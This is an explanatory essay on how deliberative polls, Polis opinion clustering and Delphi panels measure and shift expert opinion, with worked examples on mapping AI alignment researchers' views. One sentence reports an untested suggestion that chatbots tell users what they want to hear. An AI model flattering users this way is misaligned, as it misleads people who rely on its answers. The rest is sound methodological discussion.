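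The conversations about policy lasted only ten minutes on average, but the proposals that gained support were generally those that had gained support in the deliberative polls. Which model people talked to made little difference. The travel group showed no clear sign of this pattern, which suggests that the content of the conversation mattered, although that group was only a third as large, so a weak pattern would be harder to detect. It therefore seems that average opinion can shift the way it does in deliberation without people talking to each other. The same arguments are probably persuasive whether a neighbour or a chatbot makes them.

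Other people may matter more for bringing opponents together. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it barely changed after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, although the rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. The polls also had balanced briefings, expert panels and much more time, so talking with opponents is only one possible explanation.

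In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had British participants discuss issues through a language model that drafted group statements and revised them in response to criticism. The participants' views converged, while those of people who exchanged opinions directly did not, so contact with other people is apparently not enough to produce convergence.

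### Who changes places with whom

A narrower spread can hide very different changes. Suppose four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before and after a discussion, with two possible results:

| Person | Before | After: everyone moves halfway to the average | After: people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cara | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The final ratings are 3, 4, 6 and 7 in both cases, but in the second, Ana and Dev have switched sides. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling "opinion mixing" and measure it with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of people:

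τ = (pairs in the same order as before − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

In the first case, all six pairs keep their order and τ is 1. In the second, three pairs keep their order and three reverse, so τ is 0.

Goyal and colleagues applied this to two large deliberative polls that the Stanford lab ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, about bullying and safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, about generative AI, had 1,529 in four. The median τ in 2022 was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. In 2023 it was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group. Participants had a lower τ than the control group on 110 of the 115 questions.

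The difference is consistent but small. The share of pairs that reverse is (1 − τ)/2, so about 38% of pairs changed order among the 2022 participants, compared with 35% among people who only answered the survey twice. In 2023, the figures were 34% and 31%. So most of the reordering occurs even without deliberation, presumably because many people give unstable answers to questions they have rarely thought about.

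Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their views, because conformity would pull everyone towards the average and preserve their order. But conformity preserves the order only if everyone moves towards the same average, and participants talked in small groups, each with its own. Suppose the members of one group start at 2, 8 and 8, and those of another at 4, 1 and 1. If everyone adopts their group's average, the person at 2 moves to 6 and the person at 4 moves to 2, so their order reverses even if no argument persuaded them. Comparing the order of people within each group would help to separate the two explanations.

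The control groups' answers became less spread out on 112 of the 115 questions, although these groups received no briefing and had no discussion. A Delphi organiser without a control group could easily attribute convergence to feedback when repetition alone would have caused it. Among participants, the spread fell on most questions but grew on 28 of the 71 in 2022, so discussion sometimes widened disagreement.

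Goyal and colleagues used a 2021 poll on American political, climate and economic reforms, with 617 participants in 116 groups, to study what in the discussions might move people. They had language models rate 6,232 statements for support of the proposal, novelty and justification, which here meant examples or anecdotes. In groups whose average statement was one point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, average opinion rose by 1.6 points more on the scale from 0 to 10. The link was stronger in groups that justified their statements better, but novelty made no detectable difference.

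Even people who said nothing about a proposal tended to move with their group, by 1.2 points for the same difference in support. Speaking is therefore probably not necessary for views to shift, which fits the chatbot results. But a supportive statement both gives a reason and reveals what the speaker thinks, so a silent listener could be responding to either. The role of justification suggests that listeners respond to the reasons, although a vivid anecdote can persuade people without being good evidence. The analysis can't show that the statements caused the shifts, because the 2021 poll had no control group and people who had already changed their minds after reading the briefing may have spoken more supportively as a result.

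### Polling alignment researchers

Nobody seems to have run a deliberative poll of alignment researchers. The Stanford lab lists its work in *Understanding AI Adoption* and *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*. The lists include polls on AI in schools and on information integrity in Taiwan, but none of AI researchers. The closest poll is probably one for the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations gathering of officials, engineers and campaigners. Polling alignment researchers would require changing several parts of the method.

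Random sampling needs a list of the population, and alignment research has no register. An organiser could compile one from paper authors, AI company employees or grant recipients, but each source would imply a different definition of the field, and that definition can affect the results as much as deliberation does. On Field's question about turning off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 out of 5 and academics 2.93. A sample with one safety researcher for every four academics would therefore average 2.60, while an even split would average 2.11. Relative to the length of the scale, that difference is nearly as large as the biggest average shift in the poll on AI glasses. The organiser would need to publish the membership rule before inviting anyone and report each subgroup's results separately.

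The briefing would also have to be different. Alignment researchers already know the main arguments, and in the adversarial collaboration, weeks of discussion barely moved the median forecasts. New evidence might shift views more, such as unpublished test results from an AI company or a new attempt to reproduce a disputed experiment, with the people who ran it as witnesses. An ordinary briefing would suit AI researchers in general much better, since Field found that many of them are highly skilled in machine learning but have little exposure to basic safety concepts.

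Random assignment puts strangers together in a poll of the public, but in a field this small it could put a doctoral student in a group with someone who will soon review her job application. Text discussions under pseudonyms would restore some of the anonymity of a Delphi panel, although colleagues might recognise each other's favourite arguments. Control group members might also work alongside participants and hear about the discussions. If the event moved participants by one point and office conversations moved the control group by 0.4 in the same direction, the comparison would show an effect of only 0.6. Surveying both groups as soon as the event ended would limit this problem. Assigning whole organisations to one group or the other would limit it further, but a few large employers could then dominate the result.

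Such a poll would also test something different from Fishkin's polls, in which members of the public discuss a subject that most of them have never studied. Alignment researchers have spent years on their subject, often among colleagues who agree with them. If their views shifted after two days of discussion with people who hold different views, that would suggest their earlier views depended partly on whom they usually talk to.

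## Opinion clustering: grouping people by how they vote on short statements

In opinion clustering, people vote on short statements whenever it suits them, and software groups those who vote alike. This takes much less preparation and time than a deliberative poll of alignment researchers, which would require a list of people in the field, a briefing that both sides accept and several hours from each participant. The best-known program for opinion clustering is Polis, which its developers began working on in 2012. Governments, journalists and political movements have used it since.

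### Letting participants write the statements

In a Polis conversation, the organiser asks an open question and usually supplies some statements to start with. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can stop whenever they like and can add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to statements. As votes come in, the software redraws a map of who votes like whom, picks out the statements that distinguish each group and ranks statements by their support across all the groups.

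*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) presents the developers' case for their tool. They designed it to combine the advantages of surveys, which give numbers, and focus groups, which let people raise whatever matters to them. Surveys only cover questions that the organiser thought of, and focus groups can't include thousands of people. The developers also report that Polis discourages trolling, presumably because a provocative statement attracts votes but no replies. Their most consequential example is Taiwan, where members of the public used Polis to discuss how the government should regulate Uber.

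Letting participants write statements would have helped in several of the projects described above. MTAIR's map had no place for LeCun's claim that good AIs could be used against rogue ones, and the severity scale in the 272-expert Delphi panel had no category for harm to an AI. In a Polis conversation, anyone who noticed such a gap could have added the missing claim and seen how many colleagues agreed. Grouping also shows minority groups that an average would hide. A tally might show that 80% of experts support a statement, but not that the other 20% also vote together on ten others.

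However, the ban on replies makes it hard for participants to answer each other's arguments. One of the Delphi panellists used the example of a coding agent to explain why another expert's idea of a "goal" was too human. A Polis participant would have to fit that argument into a separate statement of 140 characters, and the people it was aimed at might never see it. The results also take a lot of work to interpret. Small, Vendrov and colleagues write in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) that a successful conversation needs dozens of hours of human analysis.

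### From votes to a map

The software arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement. Here is an invented example:

| | Training gives advanced AIs dangerous goals | People can always turn an AI off | Interpretability tools will expose deception |
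|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | +1 | −1 | (not seen) +0.33 |
| Expert 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Expert 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Expert 4 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Expert 1 never saw the third statement, so the software enters the average of −1, +1 and +1. But Expert 1 voted exactly like Expert 2 on the other statements, and Expert 2 disagreed with this one, so a negative number would have been a better guess. Filling gaps with averages is simple and common, but it makes people with few votes look more moderate than they probably are.

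The software limits this problem in two ways. It leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes, unless they voted on every statement, and it moves the rest further from the centre of the map the more statements they skipped. If a conversation has C statements and someone votes on V of them, the software multiplies their distance from the centre by √(C/V), so someone who votes on 25 statements out of 100 ends up twice as far out. Small and colleagues describe the seven-vote minimum as "somewhat arbitrary". They chose the square root because multiplying by C/V moved people too far in early tests.

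The number of missing votes varies widely. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. In conversations with a short list of statements, the median participant voted on 93% of them. In open-ended conversations, where participants kept adding statements, the median was about 15%, so the software had to fill in most of a typical participant's votes. An organiser who mainly wants a reliable map of experts' views should probably keep the list short, even though this loses some of the benefit of letting participants write the statements.

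With 100 statements, each participant is a point in 100-dimensional space. To draw a map, the software uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Each participant's positions along these two directions become their coordinates on the map. In the invented example, the first direction would run from people who expect dangerous goals to people who trust off switches and interpretability tools.

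A two-dimensional map loses information when people disagree about many unrelated things. Suppose experts' votes vary equally along five unrelated disputes: how soon powerful AI will arrive, whether it will deceive people, whether off switches will work, how much s-risks matter, and what governments should do. The map would keep only 40% of the variation. Two experts who completely disagree about s-risks could appear in the same place, and the software would put them in the same group because it groups people by their positions on the map, not by their original votes.

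### From a map to groups

The software finds groups with a procedure called k-means. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants and repeats this until nothing changes. (To save time, it first merges participants into up to 100 small clusters and then groups those.) It tries two, three, four and five groups and compares the results by their silhouette score. For each participant, this score is

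s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of their group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A participant who is much closer to their own group than to any other has a score near 1. The software prefers the number of groups with the highest average score, but changes the displayed number only after a new one has won four times in a row.

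This procedure can't return a single group, because b is undefined without a second one. It therefore divides people even if there is no gap between them. Suppose eight people are evenly spaced along a line, at positions 1 to 8. Two groups, 1–4 and 5–8, have an average silhouette score of 0.54. The best score is 0.44 with three groups, 0.40 with four and 0.24 with five. The procedure therefore chooses two groups, although the people at 4 and 5 have more in common with each other than with the people at the far ends of their own groups.

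If four people were instead at positions 1 to 4 and the other four at 11 to 14, two groups would score 0.83. The score therefore gives some indication of whether there is a real gap, and organisers could help readers by publishing it with the number of groups.

To describe the groups, the software looks for representative statements, meaning those that one group is much more likely to support than everyone else. It estimates the chance that a member of a group agrees with a statement as

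P = (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate at one half if nobody has voted, and stop one or two early votes from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%. Suppose a group of 10 people and a group of 40 all vote on a statement. If 2 people in the small group and all 40 in the large one agree, the estimates are 3/12 = 0.25 and 41/42 = 0.98. Members of the large group are then about 3.9 times as likely to agree. The software multiplies this ratio by a measure of statistical confidence and picks the statements with the highest results. It looks for statements that a group supports before ones that the group rejects, so a camp of sceptics that mostly rejects other people's claims may be harder to recognise from the statements picked for it.

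### What the groups share

Polis ranks possible common ground by multiplying the estimates for all the groups. Its developers call the product group-informed consensus:

score = product over all groups of (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

Here are two statements in the same conversation:

| Statement | Agree in group of 10 | Agree in group of 40 | Agree in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 30 | 38 | 9/12 × 31/42 = 0.55 |
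| Second | 2 | 40 | 42 | 3/12 × 41/42 = 0.24 |

A simple vote would rank the second statement first, because 42 people support it and only 38 support the other. The product ranks it far behind because most of the small group doesn't support it. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, intended that one small group united against a statement could keep it from scoring well, even if every other group supports it unanimously. This seems useful for AI risk, because if nine out of ten experts were relaxed about some danger and the rest shared a reason to worry, a funder would want to know before calling the matter settled.

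But the score can mislead anyone who reads it without the vote counts. A new statement with no votes gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, slightly more than the statement that 42 of the 50 people support. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, so an obscure statement can look divisive. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. If 80% of every group agrees with a statement, the score is about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. The software ranks statements without setting a minimum score, so a high rank doesn't establish consensus in the sense of agreement that meets a stated rule. Almost everyone may support the top statement, or it may just be the least unpopular.

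Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) found no sign that vague statements do best on such a measure, even though everyone can support "AI companies should take safety seriously" and put off the argument about what that requires. Their paper, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measures how ambiguous a proposal is by how much people disagree about what it would allow in concrete cases. If a share x of raters think it allows a case, the disagreement is 4x(1 − x). With 30 raters, this is 1 if they split 15 to 15 and 0.36 if they split 27 to 3. The proposal's ambiguity is the average over all the cases.

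They applied the measure to the Taiwanese conversation about Uber and three Austrian conversations about climate policy. They measured cross-group support by the lower of the two groups' agreement rates, which tends to rank statements much as the product does. More ambiguous statements did not get significantly more support in any of the four conversations. They then looked at group statements that a language model had written in the British experiment by Tessler and colleagues. As these became more ambiguous, fewer people agreed strongly and more agreed slightly or were neutral, which suggests that the vague statements lost some enthusiastic supporters. The share who disagreed changed little, so the vague statements do not seem to have won over opponents.

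This removes one reason to distrust Polis's lists of common ground, but it isn't conclusive. The raters were language models, whose scores matched those of human raters only moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.48) in the one comparison, which covered 20 university policies on free speech. The study also didn't adjust for differences such as statement length, and it covered proposals, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about facts and predictions. In CaML's poll, the ambiguous word "neglected" seems to have made people appear to disagree more than they really did, which is the opposite of the effect Dong and colleagues were looking for.

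People may also feel that a list of shared statements ignores their concerns. *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) compared Polis's summary with two alternatives in a randomised trial on a nationally representative sample. One alternative drew on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. The other drew on argumentation theory and was designed to avoid contradictory statements within one perspective. Participants judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's.

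Social choice theorists treat writing a summary like electing a committee. Suppose a summary of five statements has to represent 100 people. Sixty agree with the same five statements, and the other forty agree only with a sixth. A list of the five most popular statements would include nothing the forty agree with. Under a rule called justified representation, if any 20 people (a fifth of the total, because the list has five statements) all agree with some statement, the list must include something that at least one of them agrees with. The sixth statement therefore has to replace one of the others. Polis could also represent the forty if it put them in their own group, but justified representation guarantees them a statement even if the clustering doesn't separate them.

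People can feel represented by a summary that is inaccurate, and the participants were members of the public. Venkat also thinks the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it is ready for real conversations. But experts are well placed to notice when a summary leaves out their position, so the same test would be a sensible check on any map of the alignment debate.

### What "there are two camps" is worth

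Gelauff's figures give reason to doubt that the number of groups in a Polis conversation is a discovery about the participants, although reports often begin with it as if it were. Of the 114 conversations with a recorded number of groups, 85 (75%) had two, 20 had three, six had four and three had five.

For 112 conversations, Gelauff also recalculated the groups from the final votes, using the software's own range of two to five. The number was different in 42 of them, higher in 33 and lower in 9:

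| Number of groups | As Polis reported (114 conversations) | Recalculated (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13% |
| 4 | 5% | 13% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |

The differences arise because, when new votes come in, Polis starts its calculation from the previous map and groups, so the result depends on the order in which votes arrived as well as on what people thought. Two conversations with identical final votes could therefore end with different numbers of groups. Organisers can download the votes but not the intermediate steps, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the downloads. He doesn't claim that his own numbers are more correct, but if two reasonable calculations from the same votes give different results in more than a third of cases, the number of groups is at least partly a product of the method. The developers seem to accept this in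 principle, since The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* explains that there is no one "right way" to detect the groups.

When Polis reports two groups, how strongly this suggests two real camps depends on how often it would report two groups if there were no real camps. Suppose, for illustration, that it reports two groups in 90% of conversations with two real camps and in 70% of conversations without any. Someone who initially thought two camps were 50% likely should then raise that estimate to only 56% (0.45 / 0.80). Nobody knows the actual rates for expert groups, but an organiser could estimate the rate without camps by running the software on simulated votes from people whose opinions vary smoothly.

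Large differences between the groups on particular statements don't prove that there are separate camps either, because the software used those same votes to create the groups. In the example of eight evenly spaced people, the two groups have average positions of 2.5 and 6.5, which looks like a wide gap. A fairer test would form the groups from half of the statements and then compare their votes on the other half. If the groups still differed, that would show that people's answers to different statements are connected, but not that few people are in the middle, which is what most readers probably understand by "camps".

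Finding two camps is therefore of little use on its own. It is a reason to check whether the map shows a gap between them and whether the votes on the statements form a pattern that makes sense. That pattern is usually more useful than the number of camps. Learning that the experts who distrust off switches also expect deception would help someone planning a research programme, whether those experts form a separate camp or one end of a spectrum.

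### Two viewpoints among 111 AI experts

Field's survey linked statements rather than grouping people, though its "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" viewpoints can also give the impression that AI experts fall into two groups. Field asked respondents to rate nine statements, calculated the correlation between answers to each pair, and drew a network linking statements with a correlation of at least 0.25. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected self-preservation drives to emerge also tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

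A correlation of 0.25 is fairly weak. If two yes-or-no questions each split people evenly, it means that 62.5% of people give matching answers, compared with 50% if the questions were unrelated. Many people could therefore hold some beliefs from each viewpoint, and a good number of Field's respondents do. In the survey, 43% agreed with the "tool" statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed with the "agent" statement that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both. These people don't fit neatly into either viewpoint, but their answers aren't contradictory, since someone can think that a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it.

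The choice of statements also shaped the result. Field took them from common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, so the main pattern in the answers unsurprisingly runs from scepticism about AI safety to concern. A majority (57%) agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that we should care about, but this belief was only weakly related to the others. If the survey had included more statements about the moral status of AI, a second dimension of disagreement might have appeared.

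Field also found that people who knew more about AI safety concepts were more concerned. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with it had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Another is scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

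Only about 25 respondents (23%) were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% of them who agreed were about four people. The survey also included some AI safety researchers, who presumably knew the term. There were probably seven of them, because their averages are all multiples of one seventh, and their average of 1.29 out of 5 on the off-switch question means that none of the seven could have agreed. Without them, about four of the remaining 18 familiar respondents agreed, or 22%. This is still lower than 41%, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

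Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that familiarity leads to concern, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. In his survey, Field ran a small test of whether reading changes minds by randomly assigning respondents one of four short texts, including a warning about alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the texts had caused it. The test was also limited because a few minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with a field.

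The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, so sceptics could equally suggest that worry about AI comes from not knowing how it works. We can't tell from either correlation which group is right.

### A Polis poll on LessWrong

Nobody seems to have used Polis to map the views of alignment researchers specifically. Anthropic has used it with about a thousand adult members of the American public to help draft principles for a language model, as Gelauff notes. The closest exercise is a poll about artificial general intelligence (AGI) among users of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. It took place in late 2022, around the release of ChatGPT. The published results don't show how many of the voters worked on alignment.

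*Poll results on AGI* reports that 74 people cast 2,095 votes on 55 statements. If everyone had voted on every statement, there would have been 4,070 votes, so the software had to fill in about half of them. It sorted 70 of the voters into two groups. Group A expected AGI soon and thought it would be very dangerous, while Group B expected it later and thought it would be only somewhat dangerous.

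In Group A, 90% agreed that AGI is more likely than not before 2040. The same share agreed that an AI able to do science as well as people would be able to improve itself to superhuman levels, compared with 33% of Group B. In Group A, 79% also agreed that the chance of an AI takeover is above 15%. In Group B, 60% disagreed, and up to 40% agreed or passed.

The voters also agreed on some points. Three quarters thought companies or universities would probably build AGI before any government did, and 70% rejected the idea that making AI safe for humans is basically the same problem as cooperation between animal species. Most (64%) wanted a bigger focus on technical research and 30% passed, so at most 6% disagreed. The statement didn't specify what kind of research, or what should receive less attention in return.

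The number of groups changed during the poll. A commenter on *LessWrong Poll on AGI*, the post that launched it, saw five groups for a while before they merged into two. Later there were three stable groups for some time, and the third was people who expected AGI soon but didn't think it would be very dangerous.

This third group may have been the most useful part of the map for understanding the alignment debate, because it showed that timing and danger are separate questions. A reader who sees only the final two groups could easily think that people worry about AI because they expect it soon, and that evidence about timing would therefore settle the dispute. The people in the third group may well have kept their views when the software merged them into one of the others. An organiser could have kept the group visible by saving the results at each stage, or by cross-tabulating the votes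 on the two questions, which requires no clustering.

The same simple analysis would make CaML's poll more informative. CaML reported results one statement at a time, so readers can't tell, for example, whether the panellists who put s-risks ahead of existential risks were the same ones who thought that AI safety researchers neglect non-human suffering. Polis's clustering would be less useful. For a panel of 14, the software considers only two or three groups, and it might well have reported the half of the panel that focused on non-human welfare or suffering as one of two camps. That camp's share of the panel would have reflected whom CaML invited rather than how many alignment researchers share its views.

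## Whether experts learn from the numbers they see or only move towards them

Suppose a Delphi organiser asks five experts what share of a model's lies an interpretability tool will catch in an upcoming test. They answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The organiser shows them the median, 10%, and each of them moves halfway towards it, so the new answers are 6%, 7.5%, 10%, 20% and 35%. The range has shrunk from 58 points to 29 and the standard deviation has halved, although nobody has learned anything about the tool. The average has also fallen, from 21.4% to 15.7%, because the two highest answers were furthest from the median.

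Defenders of feedback reply that real panellists don't all move by the same proportion. They argue that the people who know least have the most reason to move, so the group should get closer to the truth. Critics think people follow the majority and whoever sounds confident, right or wrong. Both sides expect convergence, so observing it can't settle the dispute. Researchers have instead tested the two views mostly on questions with answers they can check.

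### The theory of errors

The defenders' account, known as the theory of errors, assumes that people close to the truth tend to keep their answers, while people far from it move towards the group. Suppose five experts estimate what share of lies a tool catches. The two who keep their answers average 30% and the three who change theirs average 10%, so the group averages 18%. If the three move halfway towards that, they will average 14%, and the group's average will rise to 20.4%. This makes the group more accurate if the tool catches 28% of the lies, but less accurate if it catches 10%, because the two who kept their answers would then be further from the truth. The theory therefore works only if the people who keep their answers are usually the more accurate ones.

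*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments that RAND ran in 1968. Groups of 11 to 30 students estimated facts from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, then saw their group's median and quartiles and answered again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. Students who kept their answers, whom Dalkey called "holdouts", had been more accurate in the first round than the "swingers" who changed theirs. This supports the theory that people who know more are less likely to change their answers, but the holdouts also tended to be near the median already. Some of them may have kept their answers because the feedback gave them no reason to move, rather than because they knew more.

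Dalkey also found that how far people moved depended on their distance from both the median and the true answer, but the "pull of the median" was much stronger. An unusually large number of students moved exactly to the nearest quartile, as one would expect if they wanted to stop being outliers while changing their answers as little as possible. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much, because accuracy had improved less than the narrower spread would suggest.

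Still, the students can't only have been moving towards the median. If everyone does that and nobody crosses it, the median stays where it is, as it did at 10% in the example of the five experts. So some people must have crossed the medians that improved. The whole group also beat the holdouts on 125 questions in the second round, up from 94 in the first, which shouldn't happen if the swingers only moved towards the group's average. Dalkey thought feedback had brought out knowledge people hadn't used the first time, but he couldn't explain how.

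To test whether people do better simply by thinking again, Dalkey asked two groups the same 20 questions twice without feedback. The first group answered again after 24 hours, and nine of its medians improved while nine got worse. The second answered again after half an hour, and four of its medians improved while seven got worse. Both groups then saw the median and quartiles and answered a third time. The first group improved on six questions and got worse on six, while the second improved on nine and got worse on five. Dalkey wrote that the groups "showed definite improvement with feedback", but only the second improved on more questions than it got worse on, and a split of nine to five could easily be chance.

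Rowe and Wright found that reconsidering a forecast can improve it. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), they had groups forecast economic and political events under three procedures, one of which gave no feedback. Accuracy rose under all three. They thought their results generally supported the theory of errors, but that similar improvements seemed to come from different processes. Reconsidering may help more with forecasts than with almanac questions because there is more to reconsider, although neither experiment tested this.

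### Majorities and confident people

*Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) considers how majority opinion and each person's knowledge and confidence influence whether people change their answers. The theory of errors works best if knowledge is the strongest influence. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed social psychology research and found reasons to doubt that it is.

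A majority can override a minority that is right. Suppose ten experts predict how an interpretability tool will perform. Eight say 10%, and the other two, who have run an unpublished pilot study, say 50%. After seeing that the median is 10%, the two move halfway towards it. The median stays at 10%, but the average drops from 18% to 14%. If the pilot was a good guide, the feedback has made the average less accurate, because the only two experts with evidence moved away from it. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe concluded that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and the procedure protects minority views.

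Anonymity should make it easier to disagree with a group, but it doesn't completely remove the pressure to conform. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people would give an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room had given it. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a 1955 follow-up by Deutsch and Gerard, in which people who exchanged answers anonymously conformed less than people who could see each other, but still conformed.

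Deutsch and Gerard distinguished normative influence, where people conform to fit in or avoid disapproval, from informational influence, where they treat other people's answers as evidence. Normative influence is clearly herding, but informational influence is harder to classify because a well-informed person's answer is some evidence even if they give no reason for it. A panellist who answered 60% and learns that everyone else answered below 30% might sensibly suspect they have overlooked something.

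Confidence can also mislead a panel. Panellists don't know who wrote a comment, but they can tell from its wording how confident the writer is. Bolger and Wright warn that confidence may signal status rather than expertise. In Dalkey's experiments, the students who rated themselves most highly were never more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group, and the correlation between self-rating and accuracy varied from 0.07 to 0.65. However, questions with a higher average self-rating across the group had smaller errors. An organiser can therefore use confidence to find out which questions a panel knows most about, but has less reason to give confident members extra weight.

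Panellists can also move too little. Bolger and Wright report that people usually give their own opinion too much weight relative to others'. Suppose two equally well-informed experts say 10% and 30%. If neither knows anything about the other's reasoning, both should probably move to about 20%. An expert who moves only from 10% to 12% has made little use of the other's knowledge. When a panel barely converges, its members may therefore be thinking independently or just not listening to each other.

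Bolger and Wright's remedy is to ask panellists for detailed reasoning and make sure that others consider it properly. Dalkey had tried something similar by asking students with extreme answers for their reasons and showing the rest of the group a summary, but this didn't make the answers more accurate. His result is a weak argument against showing reasons in expert panels, because the students were exchanging guesses about almanac facts. Dalkey noted that he had only piled "opinion on opinion" and had never fed back hard information. An alignment researcher who describes an unpublished experiment gives the panel something more useful.

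### Estimates in groups that see each other's answers

Experiments outside Delphi have tested social influence under tighter control. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Switzerland, such as the number of murders registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times, and between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. The researchers paid them for answers close to the truth and offered no reward for agreeing.

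When students saw each other's estimates, the spread fell sharply and the students became more confident, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer was also about one place further from the middle of the 12 ranked estimates than in groups that were not shown any. An adviser who relied on the range of answers would therefore have been more likely to miss the true answer.

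The groups became slightly more accurate, mainly those who saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to an arithmetical accident. The correct number of murders was 198, and the median first estimate across all students was 170, but a few wild guesses raised the average to 838. Most people's estimates were too low, so seeing an average that was far too high moved them in the right direction, which evidently can make a group more accurate without anyone learning anything.

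Students who expected others to see their answers also seem to have given less varied answers from the start. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that these students may have felt uneasy about being too far from everyone else. If so, some of the herding happened before they saw any feedback, and comparing the first round with later ones would miss it.

Critics of the study pointed out that individuals can become more accurate even if the group doesn't. This follows from an equation that holds for any set of estimates:

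(average − truth)² + variance = average of (estimate − truth)²

Suppose the interpretability tool in the first example catches 20% of the lies. Here are the figures for the five experts before and after they move halfway to the median:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the average | 2.0 | 18.5 |
| Variance | 467.8 | 117.0 |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 469.8 | 135.5 |

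The group's average has got worse, from 1.4 points off to 4.3, but the typical individual has improved, from about 22 points off to about 12. So the feedback helps a funder who will consult only one of these experts and harms a funder who will use the average. In Lorenz's experiment, the spread fell and the group's error did not rise, so the individuals' errors must have fallen. Becker notes that Farrell confirmed this from the original data in 2011, and also argues that the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the groups' estimates.

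Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found such an improvement in their own experiments. Becker's fuller account starts from a simple model in which each person's new estimate is

new estimate = a × own estimate + (1 − a) × average of the estimates they can see

A holdout puts all the weight on their own estimate, so their a is 1. If everyone sees everyone else and has the same a, individual estimates converge but the group's average doesn't change. The average improves if more accurate people have a higher a, as in the theory of errors. Lorenz and colleagues found that the median can also improve simply because most people guess too low, so moving towards the average raises their estimates.

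In the experiments, people answered online, saw the answers of the people they were connected to, and then revised their own. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers. The groups' estimates became more accurate in decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections. Estimates were as likely to get worse as to get better in centralised networks, where a few people had many more connections than the rest. A second experiment, on financial forecasts, found that individuals can benefit too.

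A Delphi panel is fairly decentralised if its members see only the median, since no one panellist's answer stands out. It becomes more centralised if the organiser sends everyone one person's persuasive comment.

Decentralised influence isn't always better, though. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that centralised influence tends to help if the first estimates include a few extremely high ones. Suppose the truth is 15 and five people say 10, 12, 15, 20 and 400. Their average is 91.4. If one person chosen at random gets half the total weight and the average gets the other half, the result will be between 50.7 and 55.7 in four cases out of five, which is still far from 15 but much closer than 91.4. If the person chosen is the one who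 said 400, the result will be about 246.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers showed that experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe are skewed in the same way, so Becker's results may not carry over to panels on AI risk. But Almaatouq and colleagues measured the accuracy of averages, while Delphi panels often report medians, which a few extreme answers hardly affect.

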